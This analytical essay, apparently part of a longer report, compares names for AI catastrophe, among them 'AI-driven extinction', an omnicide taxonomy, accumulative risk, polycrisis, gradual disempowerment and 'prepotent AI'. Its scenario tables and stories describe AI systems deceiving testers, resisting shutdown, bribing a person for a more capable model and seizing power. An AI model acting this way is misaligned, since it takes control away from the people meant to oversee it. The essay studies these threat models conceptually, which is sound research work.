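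The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the jingle fallacy, which is to assume that two things are the same because they share a name. Truman Kelley added the jangle fallacy, which is to assume that two things differ because their names do. Gerring complains of much the same confusion in political science, where "ideology" has at least 35 possible attributes and competes with "belief-system", "value-system" and "political culture". In the AI debate, readers commit the jingle fallacy if they assume that two people with a p(doom) of 20% must expect the same thing. They commit the jangle fallacy if they conclude that scientists issued two warnings because one newspaper describes the 2023 statement as a warning about "extinction" and another as a warning about "existential risk".

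### Banning the word

People who suspect they are arguing about a word can use what Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls the method of elimination. They stop using the word and its synonyms, then look for a sentence they still disagree about that is part of their original dispute. If they find one, the dispute has some substance. If they can't, it was probably about language.

Imagine terrorists use a chatbot to design a virus that could kill everyone. One person calls this a case of AI-driven extinction, and another says that people would be the cause. If they avoid the words "AI-driven" and "cause", they may find that they agree on all the facts: the terrorists chose to kill, the chatbot supplied the design, and they could not have managed without it. In that case they disagreed only about words. But if one of them thinks the terrorists could have found the design in a textbook,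 they disagree about a fact, which researchers could investigate. Similarly, without the word "takeoff", Yudkowsky and Christiano would still disagree about how much a slightly weaker AI would change the world.

In *Taboo Your Words*, Yudkowsky (2008) recommended a similar exercise, named after a party game in which players have to describe something like baseball without saying "bat" or "hit". It can also expose false agreement. He guessed that if someone asked a group of futurists whether artificial intelligence would arrive within thirty years, at least half would say yes. If they then had to describe what they expected to see without words like "computers" or "think", they might find that they expected very different things. The people who signed the 2023 statement could find the same if they had to describe what they feared without the word "extinction".

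Chalmers and Yudkowsky differ on what may replace the banned word. Chalmers suggests giving each meaning its own label, such as "freedom₁" for the ability to do what one wants and "freedom₂" for being the ultimate source of one's choices, and then checking whether people disagree about either. In *Taboo Your Words*, Yudkowsky warns against inventing a new word at all and asks for "outward observables and interior mechanisms" instead. Yudkowsky's rule is more useful for judging a new name for catastrophe, because without it someone could replace "doom" with "omnicide" and feel that they had explained something.

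The method has limits. Chalmers allows that some words are so basic that a language has no substitute for them. People may also be bad at rephrasing a sound idea. Vermeulen (2018), in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness*, argues that accounts like Chalmers's, which focus on the meaning of the disputed sentence, miss some verbal disputes in philosophy. Some disputes about words also have serious consequences, since whether a community counts an act as "torture" or "terrorism" can change how it treats that act, even after a philosopher has distinguished the senses.

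### Terms for regulators

Matthijs Maas's review *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* collects 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI without trying to pick the best. It distinguishes them by purpose. Researchers who want to build AI need to define their field and its goals. People who study the effects of AI need a definition that includes the technology's developers and users. Regulators need a category that officials can apply. "AGI" may therefore be a reasonable goal for engineers but a poor category for regulation, because an AI system can be dangerous without being general.

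For regulation, the review cites six requirements from the legal scholar Jonas Schuett. A term should not cover too much or too little, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. The review also mentions "ex ante clarity", meaning that people can tell whether a model falls under the definition before it is deployed, or ideally before it is developed. These requirements can conflict. The threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in the American bills is precise, and developers can tell in advance whether they will cross it, but it excludes any dangerous system that takes less computing to train.

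Clarity in advance matters even more for a term like "human extinction", because nobody would be left to classify an actual case. People can apply the term only to forecasts, stories and warning signs.

### Five questions for a proposed name

These sources suggest five questions to ask about a new name for an AI catastrophe:

| Question | Where it comes from | The name fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Does it pick out cases that existing terms miss? | Gerring's differentiation and the jangle fallacy | A familiar term already has the same extension |
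| Does it state actors and causal steps? | Yudkowsky's observables and mechanisms | Quite unrelated stories fit it equally well |
| Would different evidence count for or against it? | Carnap's fruitfulness | Every finding would affect it and an older term in the same way |
| Does it call for a different response? | The regulatory purpose in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* | People who accept it would do nothing differently |
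| Can two people apply it and agree? | Carnap's exactness and Schuett's precision | They sort the same stories differently |

### "AI-driven extinction"

The trouble with this phrase is the word "driven", which has at least three ordinary uses. A chauffeur-driven car has a driver who steers it. In a data-driven policy, people make the decisions and use data as a tool. In a wind-driven fire, the wind decides nothing, but it spreads a fire that may have started for some other reason. "AI-driven" could follow any of these patterns:

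| Role of AI | Example | Evidence that would make it more likely | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | AI systems pursue their own goals and kill everyone | Models deceive their testers or resist shutdown | Research on the goals of AI systems and on ways to control them |
| Tool | Terrorists use AI to design a virus that kills everyone | Beginners with AI succeed at laboratory work that they would otherwise fail at | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA |
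| Background condition | AI speeds up military decisions, a false alarm starts a nuclear war, and nobody survives | Armies leave their commanders less and less time to decide | Agreements that give people time to check an alarm |

One test is whether a new term picks out cases that existing terms miss. "AI-driven extinction" is narrower than "extinction" because it excludes causes such as asteroids, but "extinction from AI", the phrase used in the 2023 statement, already excludes them. If "AI-driven" meant that AI had to be the agent, the term would be narrower than both, though "extinction through AI takeover" expresses that more clearly.

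The meaning chosen for a term can greatly change its estimated probability. Christiano put the chance of most humans dying at 20%, and attributed 11 percentage points of that to takeover. His figure for "AI-driven mass death" would therefore be 11% if AI had to be the agent, and up to 20% if AI could also be a tool or background condition.

The phrase names AI but doesn't specify its role, any other actors or any steps. The AI professor Nello Cristianini made a similar complaint about the 2023 statement in the week it came out. He wrote in Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”* that the signatories had given "no tangible scenario" for extinction. The Center for AI Safety's website listed eight broad kinds of risk, but weaponization was the only one he could connect to human extinction, and the main concern there seemed to be chemical weapons, which are already illegal.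 He thought people who claim a risk of extinction have to explain how it could happen, because otherwise the public is left with "a generic sense of alarm" and nothing to do about it.

Cristianini is right that nobody can act on the word alone. But the lack of a detailed path to catastrophe is only weak evidence that the danger is small. A beginner can expect to lose to Deep Blue without knowing which moves it will play. That prediction relies on Deep Blue's record against human players, and no AI has a record of defeating humanity, so people who use the comparison still have to argue that AI could gain a similar advantage over humanity.

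The phrase "AI-driven extinction" also fails the test of evidence, because one finding can make extinction by an agent less likely and extinction with a tool more likely. In the 100 invented futures described earlier, 8 extinctions came from AI takeover and 3 from human misuse of AI. If researchers discovered that AI systems reliably obey whoever is using them, extinctions from takeover might fall to 4, while those from misuse might rise to 7 because terrorists would get more dependable help. The total would still be 11, so anyone who followed only the probability of "AI-driven extinction" would think the discovery made no difference, even though human misuse would now be the more likely cause.

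Only a few measures would reduce all the dangers in the table, and the obvious one is to stop developing more capable AI. The phrase may therefore suit someone who campaigns for a halt and cares little which kind of extinction it prevents, but it doesn't help an official divide a budget between DNA screening and research on AI goals.

Whether two people can apply the phrase and agree is something that anyone could test in an afternoon. Give two readers the same 20 stories about human extinction and ask which are AI-driven. Suppose each reader picks 14, and they give the same answer for 14 of the 20 stories, or 70%. That sounds respectable, but two people who each said yes to 70% of the stories at random would agree on

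0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

of them. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

(0.70 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.29

A score of 0 means the readers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. They would probably disagree most about stories in which AI helped only a little, such as by saving a terrorist a week of reading. They should agree more if asked instead whether an AI system chose to kill people, but that question covers only one of the three meanings.

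### A taxonomy of omnicide

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, wanted to answer the question "But how?", which people often ask after hearing that AI could cause extinction. Their term "AI-driven omnicide" contains the same unclear word as "AI-driven extinction". The useful information comes from the way they divide it. They ask whether an intent to kill lay behind the deaths and, if so, who had that intent. This gives five classes, each with a story:

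| Class | Story |
|---|---|
| Unintentional | Robots gain legal rights and take over jobs and political offices. Solar panels for machines become more profitable than farming, and most people starve. |
| Intentional, by states | Countries program fleets of drones to retaliate when an enemy crosses a "red line". Each attack sets off another, until almost everyone is dead. |
| Intentional, by institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments. One releases a deadly pathogen and keeps the vaccine for its employees. |
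| Intentional, by individuals | Small groups that want to kill everyone practice with AI in simulated worlds until their plan works. |
| Intentional, by AI | A social media AI bribes someone for a copy of a more general system, and the two systems take power. After a war, they use the remaining people as raw material. |

These divisions do much better on the five questions than the name does. For example, a rule that a person must approve every counterattack might stop the drone war but wouldn't affect the company with the pathogen. Critch and Tsimerman also say that the classes need different preventive measures. They don't propose any, because most solutions raise political questions about who should have the power to prevent omnicide.

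The classes still don't specify a mechanism. "Intentional omnicide by states" identifies who meant to kill, but the drones and red lines come from the story, and a story about nuclear missiles would fit the same class. The classes also still don't explain how much AI has to contribute for a catastrophe to be "AI-driven". AI appears only in the last class, so the same two questions would sort a nuclear war in a world without computers.

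Critch and Tsimerman claim that every omnicide falls into at least one of their five classes, and this seems to be true. Every omnicide is either intended or not, so that division can't leave anything out. The list of who can have the intent might be incomplete, but it is hard to find a realistic gap. Even a leaderless movement of millions, which is neither an institution nor the "relatively small group" in their description of individuals, is surely made up of individuals.

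An extinction need not be an omnicide, because humanity could die out from having too few children. Critch and Tsimerman openly leave this case out and apologize in case the omission is a mistake. Omnicide also includes the killing of almost everyone, which the species might survive. If an omnicide left 1% of people alive, there would still be about 80 million of them. This weakens Critch and Tsimerman's claim that human survival tautologically requires preventing all five.

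An exhaustive list also isn't necessarily informative. Dividing omnicides by the day of the week on which they begin would be exhaustive too. It matters more whether people can sort cases reliably, and the word "intent" makes this difficult. In one standard story about AI catastrophe, Bostrom's machine turns the solar system into computing hardware. It doesn't aim to kill anyone, though it may well foresee that everyone will die. This is an unintentional omnicide if intent means having death as an aim, but an intentional omnicide by AI if foreseeing certain death is enough.

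"Intentional" can mislead in another way. Critch and Tsimerman follow a legal doctrine about murder and call an omnicide intentional if someone meant to kill only some people and almost everyone died as a result. The governments in their drone story commit "intentional omnicide", although none of them wanted to wipe out humanity.

Some scenarios fit several classes, so Critch and Tsimerman put each one in the first class in their table that fits. This prevents double counting but makes any tally depend on the table's order. For example, if 60 scenarios included 30 with an intent to kill by states only, 20 by AI only and 10 by both, states would get 40 under their rule and AI would get 20. If the AI class came first, each would get 30. Their own story about AI includes a war between human supporters and opponents of the machines, so a strict reader might put it in an earlier class.

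### Why a name without a mechanism can still be useful

Some useful names would have failed strict tests. Doctors adopted the name AIDS in 1982, before anyone had identified the virus that causes it. The name covered a pattern of illness and helped doctors in different cities report and compare cases. There are no cases of AI-driven extinction to compare, so the parallel is far from exact. But a broad name might bring together people who study engineered viruses, military AI and the goals of AI systems, and some of them might find a measure that helps with more than one danger.

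A name can also make a subject easier to raise. Critch and Tsimerman point out that each person in a group may find omnicide plausible and still feel odd about being the first to mention it. Repeating a phrase that officials and scientists already use takes less nerve than describing robots covering the world's farmland with solar panels.

A legal definition can be more useful if it leaves out how the harm happens. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk sets a threshold for casualties and damage. If a law applied only to damage from cyberattacks, a developer whose system caused the same damage in some other way would escape it. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* describes a similar advantage in terms that don't specify how developers build an AI system. It adds that environmental policy is still meaningful even though people disagree about what counts as "the environment". Even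 a term as disputed as "AGI" lets the public question companies about their announced goal, though using it may also make AGI seem inevitable.

*Choosing between alternative concepts in a worrisome world*, a political science conference paper, argues that the usual criteria leave out the value judgements behind many choices of concept, and proposes "concern" as another criterion. That might favor "extinction" over a more exact term that sounds like a technical fault. But people could use such a criterion to defend any sufficiently alarming word.

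The philosopher Peter Strawson made a more general objection to Carnap, that replacing an unclear concept with an exact one doesn't solve the original problem but changes the subject. Carnap replied that the original problem often comes from the unclear wording, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A worried parent who asks how likely AI is to kill everyone may feel that five classes of omnicide are no answer. But because the first-match rule puts every omnicide in exactly one class, anyone who has a probability for each class can add them up. With invented figures in the order of the table,

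2% + 1% + 0.5% + 1.5% + 4% = 9%

The parent gets a total and can see where most of it comes from, so in this case the division doesn't change the subject.

### Whether anyone can change how people use words

Even a clearly better term is of little use if nobody adopts it. Gerring calls inventing a word the "greatest violation" of familiarity, and notes that old terms stay in use after new ones arrive. Attempts to tidy a vocabulary can therefore enlarge it. Critics of "slow takeoff", for example, proposed several replacements, but people kept saying "slow". Gerring also quotes Virginia Woolf's view that laying down laws for words is "worse than useless". Terms also go out of fashion. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* notes that "strong AI", which dominated early philosophical debates, has lost ground to "AGI", so an analysis that depends heavily on one term may quickly look dated.

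Reformers sometimes succeed, usually within a group that recognizes their authority. Linnaeus, the Swedish naturalist, classed whales as mammals in 1758. Almost a century later, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, whom Chalmers uses as an example, insisted that the whale is a fish while accepting that it has lungs and warm blood. Biologists had the concept they needed, and the whaler could still call whales fish without necessarily disagreeing with them about any fact about whales.

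People who write a survey or a law can likewise define "extinction" or "AI-driven" in their own text, though respondents and judges may still read the words in their ordinary sense. Journalists and campaigners cannot set definitions this way, but they can write "extinction by a virus that terrorists design with AI", which readers will understand without learning a new term.

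## Recent coinages tested: gradual disempowerment and its rivals

Between January 2024 and May 2025, researchers proposed four names for AI catastrophes that build up over years: accumulative risk, industrial dehumanization, gradual disempowerment and polycrisis. These names describe only about two dangers, though an official who saw all four might think there were four to prepare for. One is that AI damages society until society breaks down, and the other is that society keeps working but no longer needs people.

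### When society breaks

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls the familiar scenario of a superintelligence suddenly seizing control a "decisive" risk. Under Kasirzadeh's alternative, the "accumulative" hypothesis, AI causes a long series of less severe disruptions that wear down society's resilience until "some stressor event triggers unrecoverable collapse".

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a society can recover from any shock smaller than 100, and that the harms from AI lower that limit by 5 a year. At first, the society would recover from a cyberattack of size 60 in about a month. Nine years later the limit would be 55, and the same attack would end civilization. Newspapers would report a sudden catastrophe, although most of the damage had come before the attack.

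Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a story set in 2035. Convincing fakes have made it nearly impossible to tell what is real, criminals break into homes through smart refrigerators, governments watch everybody, and automated trading has made markets unstable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

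The weakest step is the last one, from a terrible crisis to one that humanity never recovers from. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without wiping out humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, giving Covid-19 as an example. But Covid-19 shows only that a crisis can spread everywhere, since economies and supply chains largely recovered from it.

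Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides a similar story into three claims. AI causes several kinds of harm, the harms interact, and together they cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. The second claim is that, for harms A and B,

harm(A and B together) > harm(A alone) + harm(B alone)

and by a wide margin. For example, cyberattacks might do 10 units of damage alone, disinformation 5 alone, and the two together 40. Bales argues that this could happen because some harms weaken society's ability to deal with others, and he describes four ways:

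- Unemployment and inequality lead to unrest, which weakens the state.
- Repeated emergencies exhaust governments and hospitals.
- Rich people with private hospitals and gated communities don't notice the trouble or have little reason to act.
- Disinformation prevents people from agreeing on what is wrong.

Bales suggests three ways the crises could become an existential catastrophe without a final shock. A few people, companies or countries could gain extreme power and keep it. People could hand over so many decisions to AI that no human is in charge. Or AI systems could take over. The third is surprising because he assumes that nobody will build an AI with insatiable goals in the coming decades. But he allows that this could change later, and argues that a weakened society would be easier to conquer. He mentions a theory that the Spanish conquered much of South America more easily than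 North America because power in South America was more concentrated, so a single strike could capture more of it. A polycrisis could therefore cause an AI takeover as well as being an alternative to one.

If either account is right, we should see disruptions spread further and take longer to repair. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a disruption of this general kind, but one incident can't show whether society's resilience is falling. Kasirzadeh leaves open which early signals would show that a system is near its limit, which is a serious gap in a theory about limits.

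For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh recommends a network of local and regional bodies that monitor AI's effects, much as environmental agencies monitor pollution. She would keep strict central controls for decisive risks. She also wants people who study bias or privacy and people who study extinction to treat their subjects as connected, since bias and privacy violations could lead to extinction. Bales tentatively suggests preventing concentrations of power and protecting society's ability to think and cooperate.

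### When society no longer needs people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a society that may look very successful. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today partly because they depend on people. Around 60% of American GDP goes to labor, and consumers, most of whom live on wages, account for around 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which limits how badly they can treat people.

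The causal chain runs roughly like this:

1. AI becomes better or cheaper than people at nearly all work, including management and government.
2. Companies and states that still rely on people fall behind their competitors, so most of them hand over work and decisions to AI.
3. Institutions have less reason to serve people, and people lose the leverage they had as workers, customers and taxpayers.
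4. Losses in one area cause losses in others, for example when companies use the profits of automation to lobby for fewer restrictions on it.
5. People can no longer command meaningful resources or influence what happens, and they have no way back.

States that rely on oil revenue are a partial precedent for step 3. They depend less on taxpayers, and Kulveit and colleagues note that their citizens are less engaged in politics.

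The paper separates "relative" from "absolute" disempowerment. In an economy that produces 100 units a year, people might receive 60. If AI raised production to 2,000 but people's share fell to 6%, they would receive 120 units. They would be twice as rich but have a tenth of their former share of the economy. This is relative disempowerment, and in Bales's vocabulary these people could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated. But because their share is so small, AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy. If necessities became four times as expensive, their 120 units would buy what 30 used to, leaving them poorer than before. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs in an apparently wealthy economy.

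Critch (2024) describes much the same process with a more definite ending. He uses "industrial dehumanization" to mean the automation of enough industries to sustain an economy without people as producers or consumers, after which humanity dies out. His post explaining the idea, *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, calls the process "effectively consensual for at least a small fraction of humans". One driver is successionism, the view that AI should replace humanity.

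Critch is also the only one of the four to give dates. In the passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he puts a 50% chance on people gradually ceding control of the Earth in a way that leads to extinction, through pollution, resource depletion, war or all three. Of those 50 percentage points, he places 40 between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. (Another copy of *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* has 44 points instead of 40, which would make the total 55%.) He presents these figures as his own beliefs, and nobody could derive them from the causal story, but the dates make it possible for events to prove him wrong.

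Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring labor's and AI's shares of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, how much AI spends without supervision, how much popular culture people still create, and how complex laws have become. Researchers could test Critch's idea with a narrower measure. He diagrammed the minimal set of industries that could do without people entirely, and researchers could track how many of them still need human workers or customers. If automated mines, power plants and robot factories traded mostly with one another, that would be strong evidence for his view.

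Possible responses include mandatory human oversight of important decisions, limits on what AI systems can own, taxes on AI revenue, and faster and more representative democratic processes. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because a country that gives up the economic benefits may lose power to one that doesn't. Redistribution can also backfire, because people who live on state payments lose the leverage they had as taxpayers, and the state gains leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. Critch favors developing industries that specifically serve humans, especially healthcare, which is why he works in it. One reader could not see how encouraging such industries would work in practice.

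### Where the four names differ

| Name | Needs a trigger event? | Needs misaligned AI? | What happens to people | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulative risk | Yes | No | Civilization collapses for good, or everyone dies | Local monitoring of many smaller harms |
| Polycrisis | No | Only if it ends in AI takeover | They lose power or live badly, and may die | Limits on concentrated power |
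| Gradual disempowerment | No | No | They lose influence, and may later die | Measurement, and protection of human influence |
| Industrial dehumanization | No | No, though loss of control can start it | Everyone dies | Industries that serve human needs |

The two mechanisms can occur separately. A society could become dangerously fragile while people still did nearly all the work, and a stable, peaceful society could leave people with no influence. Different evidence would also support each. If labor's share of GDP fell from 60% to 30% over ten years while cyberattacks became rarer and trust in governments rose, that would count in favor of gradual disempowerment and against accumulative risk. If labor's share stayed at 60% while each blackout lasted longer than the one before, the evidence would favor accumulative risk instead.

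Names for the same mechanism are harder to tell apart. Accumulative risk and polycrisis differ mainly in the trigger, and Bales calls his discussion and Kasirzadeh's complementary. Gradual disempowerment and industrial dehumanization differ mainly in whether everyone has to die. Kulveit and colleagues say that a category in an earlier taxonomy by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell "matches ours". Budgeting separately for gradual disempowerment and industrial dehumanization would come close to the jangle fallacy. Polycrisis covers some of both mechanisms, because one of its routes to catastrophe is people gradually handing over control to AI.

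Industrial dehumanization is the hardest recent term to separate from older names. A reader of *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, another version of Critch's post, objected that AI powerful enough to escape control would probably kill everyone quickly, before an automated economy could do it slowly. Critch partly agreed. He thought loss of control would be the most likely explanation if everyone were dead by 2035, but he included cases in which loss of control leads to industrial dehumanization. The term therefore describes how people die and leaves open whether AI systems were obeying anyone.

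"Gradual" can cause the same confusion as "slow" in "slow takeoff". By Critch's dates, a gradual process could begin in 2030 and kill the last human within 20 years.

Merging the names carelessly also causes trouble. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment together under "gradual loss of control", a category close to passive loss of control in the International AI Safety Report. Its definition, like Kasirzadeh's, includes a critical event that triggers the catastrophe. But in its example, AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford to survive, and none of this has to happen suddenly. Anyone who used this definition to monitor gradual disempowerment might wait for a critical event that never happens.

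### Ordinary change, or misalignment, under a new name

A skeptic could say that gradual disempowerment is just economic change with a frightening name, since machines have replaced workers for centuries, companies have always lobbied, and many governments have ignored their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues accept much of this and use the tobacco industry as one of their own examples. But they argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones, whereas AI may do the complex ones too. Even the cruelest governments have needed human police, and institutions that failed to meet people's basic needs eventually collapsed. If AI removed these limits, that would be new.

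This answer is good only if AI replaces nearly all human work. Bales points out that automation can also raise productivity and create new jobs, as computers created a need for IT support. If that continues, workers will keep much of their leverage, and the inequality that remains will be a familiar problem. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much human work AI replaces, which economists can track year by year.

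Another objection is that gradual disempowerment is just misalignment under a new name. If every AI did what its user wanted, people could ask their AI systems to protect their influence. But this may not be enough if the users are competing. Imagine ten shipping companies whose AI systems all accurately report that human managers keep people in charge but raise costs by 5%. An owner who keeps the managers loses customers to those who don't. All ten owners might therefore dismiss their managers, even if they would all prefer a world with human managers and every AI obeys its user. Kulveit and colleagues argue more generally that society can drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows its instructions.

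The vocabulary of "Gradual Disempowerment" makes the point harder to see. The paper uses "alignment" for how well any system, whether an AI, an economy or a state, satisfies what people want, and it has chapters on a "misaligned economy" and "misaligned states". Gradual disempowerment is misalignment by definition in that sense, but not in the usual sense, which concerns the goals of AI systems. The objection still has some force, because very capable and loyal AI might help the ten owners reach an agreement. "Gradual Disempowerment" suggests AI delegates that argue for people's interests.

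Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that both Kulveit's paper and Kasirzadeh's treat people as onlookers. In their scenarios, he argues, feedback loops only make matters worse and nobody seriously fights back. As examples of resistance, he mentions the Luddites, who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. He also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", since Europe, China and the United States have such different institutions. The European Union, for example, may be better able to cushion the loss of jobs.

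The charge is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues recognize that people can vote, strike, boycott and rebel, but argue that these things stop working once companies don't need workers and AI can run the police. The Luddites are also weak evidence against them, because although they show that people resist, Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. His better point is that people who see the danger early could act while they still have jobs, votes and money to withhold. *Gradual Disempowerment* explains in much more detail why resistance would fail late than why it would fail early.

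Jedlička also coins the term "social singularity" for a break in social life that people bring about because they expect a technological singularity. The term covers cases that "technological singularity" misses, since a violent revolt over AI could happen even if superhuman machines never arrived. But anyone who hears the phrase has to first work out which singularity people are expecting, and "singularity" already had too many meanings.

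### What the name contributed

Writers had described slow catastrophes before 2024. Bostrom's 2002 list of "whimpers" included one in which evolution erodes humanity's potential or its core values. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano proposed that machine learning could help people get what they can measure at the expense of what they value, and called the result a "slow-rolling catastrophe". Bales gives GDP as an example of such a measure, since a highly polluting industrial policy might raise it without improving anyone's life. Christiano's version was not slow throughout, since he also warned of patterns in AI systems that expand their own influence and eventually cause sudden breakdowns.

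In a 2021 essay on what multipolar failure looks like, Critch wrote about catastrophes that involve many AI systems instead of one. Two years later, he and Russell described a "production web", in which automated companies trade mainly with one another until they have no commercial reason to protect humans. This scenario closely resembles steps 2 and 3 of gradual disempowerment.

The idea already had names, but they were not very helpful on first hearing. "What failure looks like" could refer to almost any kind of failure, and "production web" could be mistaken for a logistics term. "Gradual disempowerment" gives the outcome and the pace, but not the cause. A president who abolished elections one province at a time would be gradually disempowering people without any AI. The name therefore fails the test of stating actors and causal steps, and readers have to get those from the paper.

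The paper drew a quick response. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that he had been trying to say a version of this for a while "with little success", and he headed the next part of his post "We Finally Have a Good Paper". The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences, published a version in 2025 as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. That summer, GideonF described a "small but growing literature" on the subject in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment*. Four of the paper's authors mentored GideonF in the training program that produced the post, so it is not independent evidence of the term's spread. *Human empowerment in an AI society*, a later forum post, calls gradual disempowerment "one of the central failure modes of advanced AI".

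Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About* calls the danger of a slow loss of human standing "human domestication" and considers it more likely than extinction. It describes beneficial collaboration with AI turning into dependence. Unlike "disempowerment," which suggests only loss, "domestication" suggests comfort and an owner. The two scenarios overlap a good deal, and Kulveit and colleagues compare disempowered people to cattle on an industrial farm.

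We can't tell how much of the response was due to the name, because the name came with a long and careful argument. The paper also had six authors from several institutions, who went on to train others, and it appeared when AI was improving fast. Mowshowitz was pleased to have a good paper, and he might have been just as pleased if its title had been "Industrial Dehumanization". Comparing the four names doesn't help much either, since one comes from a forum post, two from single-author philosophy papers and one from a paper by a team. A fair test would give similar groups of researchers the same paper under different names and count how many in each group still used the idea a year later.

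The phrase "gradual disempowerment" can apparently now be used without the argument it was coined for. Jedlička applies it to a whole class of scenarios, including one that Kasirzadeh published a year before the name appeared. Her scenario requires a sudden collapse and does not require AI to make people unnecessary. A reader who learned the term from Jedlička's critique would have a broader and vaguer idea of it than a reader of the original paper.

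### An exact term: prepotent AI

Several years earlier, Critch had helped coin a much more exact term, "prepotent". He and David Krueger defined it in their 2020 paper, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES). An AI system or technology is prepotent if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat at least as much as humanity itself has, and no group of people could then stop or reverse the transformation, even if all of them agreed to try.

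Two readers applying this definition should usually classify a system the same way. A harmless program that copies itself so widely that nobody can delete it is not prepotent, because it doesn't transform the Earth. The condition about human agreement also makes a distinction that none of the four newer names makes. In the early years of gradual disempowerment, people could still switch off the automated economy if they all agreed to, but competition keeps them from agreeing. The AI systems running it would together become prepotent only when even a unanimous decision could no longer stop them. It seems important to have a word for that point, because the treaty people need beforehand would be useless after it.

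The term "prepotent AI" is exact without specifying a mechanism. It also doesn't imply that anything has gone wrong, since a prepotent AI might transform the Earth in ways that everybody likes.

Even the inventors of "prepotent" have not relied on it when naming later ideas. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Krueger co-wrote, discusses ARCHES among related work and quotes its advice about the side effects of many interacting AI systems, but leaves out "prepotent". Critch has since built his warnings around "industrial dehumanization" and "omnicide". Finding out how many other researchers use the term would take a count of the papers that cite ARCHES, but these few cases show that an exact definition doesn't guarantee that even a term's inventors will keep using it. "Gradual disempowerment" gives listeners a rough idea straight away, which is enough for people to start repeating a phrase, while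 "prepotent" means almost nothing to someone who hasn't read the definition.
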